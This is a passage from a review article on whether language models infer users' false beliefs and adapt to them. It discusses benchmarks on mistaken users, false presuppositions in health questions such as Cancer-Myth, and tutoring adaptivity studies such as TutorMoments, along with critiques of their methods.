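One control addresses part of this problem. Solutions generally improved when the researchers gave models the user's actual belief and background, but every model's average score fell when the belief and background came from an unrelated case. The content of the belief therefore matters, not just the presence of a paragraph about the user. However, because every belief in the set is false, the actual belief also reveals which explanation to reject. As a further control, researchers could tell the model only that the user may be mistaken. If that worked as well as asking for the belief, the hint would explain the gain.

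Accurate information about the user's beliefs didn't always help either. Qwen3-8B, a small model, usually gave better solutions when it received beliefs inferred by a group of models, but its score on software cases without any history fell from 8.4 to 7.3.

Training can also make a model more likely to question a request. Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 6,522 similar cases, rewarding it for identifying the user's belief and background as well as for its solution. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. Its score on culture rose by 9 points although the training data contained no cases about culture, which suggests that the habit carries over to new subjects, at least in cases written by the same procedure. The experiment didn't include a model rewarded only for its solutions, so it is unclear how much the rewards for inferring beliefs contributed.

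The synthetic users are more stubborn than many real ones. The program that wrote the histories had instructions to keep each user acting on the false belief and trying harder after failures. Real people often express doubts or change their minds, which could make their beliefs harder to infer but easier to correct.

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the tested models. Its solution ratings matched those of human graders 83 percent of the time in a sample of 300 cases, and it didn't rank itself first. Bias toward its own answers is also unlikely to explain the main result, because that result compares each model with itself under two prompts.

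Two experiments on cooperation between AI agents don't use a model judge or assume that somebody is mistaken. In HiddenBench, a set of 65 puzzles with fixed answers, each agent has only part of the information. When the researchers told the agents to consider what the others might know or lack, scores rose from 67.4 to 75.3 for Qwen3.8-27B and from 71.5 to 79.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Both models also improved on a set of web research questions. The instructions, which were published in full, also included practical advice, such as sharing evidence that others may lack, so the gains don't come purely from thinking about beliefs.

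### False assumptions inside questions

Failing to correct a false belief behind a health question can do harm. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) contains 585 expert-verified questions about cancer that contain false assumptions. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each corrected the assumption in at most 30 percent of the questions. The questions are deliberately difficult, so this figure doesn't show how often assistants miss false assumptions in ordinary use. The models' medical answers were otherwise fairly good. Three cancer specialists reviewed answers to questions from real patients, and GPT-4-Turbo averaged 4.13 out of 5.

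Newer models still fail to challenge many false assumptions. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested several widely used models on health, science and general knowledge. Reasoning models were 2 to 11 percent more accurate than others, but left 26 to 42 percent of false assumptions unchallenged. Their answers also varied with how strongly the user expressed the assumption.

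These failures are less direct evidence than SimpleToM's, since a model may miss a false assumption because it doesn't know the relevant fact. It may also correct one by checking the facts, without considering the user. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the same model about the fact on its own and about what the user believes.

The way a test presents the question matters too. *MedRedFlag* (2026) gives the model a patient's question and tells it only to answer as well as it can. Unlike in BASIS, nothing in the prompt hints that the patient may be wrong. GPT-5 then checks whether the answer directly addresses each false assumption in the question.

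The usual way to handle false assumptions in a question is to have a model list the question's assumptions, check each against the facts and challenge any that fail. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that this can make answers to ordinary questions worse, because a weak fact-checker rejects true assumptions that it can't prove. Most real questions contain only true assumptions, so tests that focus on questions with false ones don't measure this harm.

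Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions contain a false assumption, and a checker catches 80 percent of those but also rejects the assumptions in 10 percent of the other questions. It makes 40 useful corrections and wrongly contradicts 95 users. It would seem to work well if it were tested only on the 50 questions with false assumptions.

Fact-checking also misses many of the mistakes that matter to an assistant. The programmer's request to reinstall a package, for example, contains no false statement. *XYBench* (2026) tests this kind of mistake, in which the user is wrong about how to divide up a problem or which method will solve it. An assistant can notice such a mistake only by working out the user's goal and checking whether the requested step would achieve it.

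### Whether tutoring advice depends on the student

Tutoring is a useful test because a tutor's prompt can contain detailed evidence of what the student knows. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, removed parts of that evidence to see whether the models' advice changed. They took 75 moments from sessions in which children solved equations with a tutoring program while a parent helped. Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o suggested messages for the parent to send. The full prompt included five items: the child's correct steps, the child's incorrect steps, the relevant skills, the program's hints and its suggested next step. Each of the other versions left out one of these items.

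Borchers and Shou then converted each of the 1,350 responses into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how much the responses differed between prompts with and without each item. Only one of the 15 comparisons showed a significant change. Llama 3 70B gave different advice when the prompt left out the child's errors (*p* = 0.035). Borchers and Shou conclude that even the best of the three models only marginally matched the adaptivity of a conventional tutoring program.

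However, the test was much too strict to establish that the advice stayed the same. It counted a change only if the two responses were further apart than randomly paired responses, and random pairs nearly always come from different moments, often with different equations. To count as a change, removing a child's errors had to alter the advice more than switching to another moment usually would. In 11 of the 15 comparisons, *p* was above 0.9, so the paired responses were more alike than random ones, but they could still differ in ways that matter to a child. A better test would compare the difference between paired responses with the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt.

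In *Can Vision Language Models Be Adaptive in Mathematics Education?*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models that can read diagrams answer ten mathematics questions for invented pupils with high, intermediate or low achievement. Experts rated how well each response suited its pupil, and the ratings didn't differ significantly between the three groups. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models teach everyone in the same way, but a tutor that adapted perfectly to every pupil would also get equal ratings. The ratings were also related to how much information about the pupil the prompt contained, which is more informative. No model met more than 71 percent of the adaptivity criteria for any group.

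*TutorBench* reports similar results for tutoring skill in general. Its 1,490 expert-written samples test whether a model can adapt an explanation to a student's confusion, comment on the student's work and give useful hints. None of the 16 leading models tested scored above 56 percent.

### Help that the student doesn't need

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues tested whether language models help less when a student is ready to do more. Experienced mathematics teachers read transcripts of real tutoring sessions and marked moments when the student needed support, such as having a problem broken into steps, or was ready for a challenge, such as explaining a correct answer. The test, called TutorMoments, uses 260 moments of each kind. A language model reads the transcript up to that point and takes over as tutor for three turns, with Claude Opus 4.6 playing the student.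 Claude Opus 4.8 then classifies the tutor's actions.

One prompt just told the models to use everything they knew about great tutoring. The other explained when to support a student, when to challenge one and why too much help is a problem. In the table, a tutor gets credit for supporting or challenging a student only if it also avoids giving too much help.

| Tutor and prompt | Gave support when needed | Challenged students who were ready | Avoided excess help |
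|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, plain | 61.5% | 20.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, detailed | 85.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, plain | 72.7% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed | 89.6% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.5, plain | 26.9% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed | 77.3% | 53.1% | 66.5% |
| Human tutors | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 gave too much help in more than four out of five moments. This is consistent with models' tendency to tell unnecessarily in Ackerman's game, although here the models could reason first. The human tutors did no better than most of the models, but the comparison is unfair to them because the teachers were told to mark moments when the tutoring was ineffective.

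The detailed prompt greatly improved the scores, but not necessarily because the models became better at judging what a student needed. A tutor that offers some support and some challenge in every three-turn exchange can score well in both kinds of moment. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how much each tutor's mix of actions differed between the two kinds. The difference was 0.179 for human tutors. For Claude Opus 4.8, it hardly changed with the detailed prompt, from 0.173 to 0.181, even though the model's score for challenging students quadrupled. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it rose from 0.143 to 0.310, so that model did adapt its actions more to the kind of moment.

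The detailed prompt also described what the test rewards, so the plain prompt better shows what a model does unasked. The scoring is imprecise too. When the researchers checked it against teachers' descriptions of human sessions, it found only 55 percent of the challenges the teachers had noted. Teachers don't always agree on what a student needs, either. When several commented on whether a moment was right for a challenge, they were unanimous 63 percent of the time. The students in the replays are simulated, so the test doesn't measure whether anyone learned more.

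Few studies connect all of these steps. In Adak and colleagues' audit of 88 tutoring studies, 77 evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only 34 measured an outcome for the learner or the task. Nine linked an estimate of the learner's knowledge to a choice of help and an outcome, but the audit didn't require them to show that the outcome updated the estimate and changed the next piece of help. Adak and colleagues argue that researchers should test the link between the estimate and the help by changing the estimate and checking whether the help changes with it.
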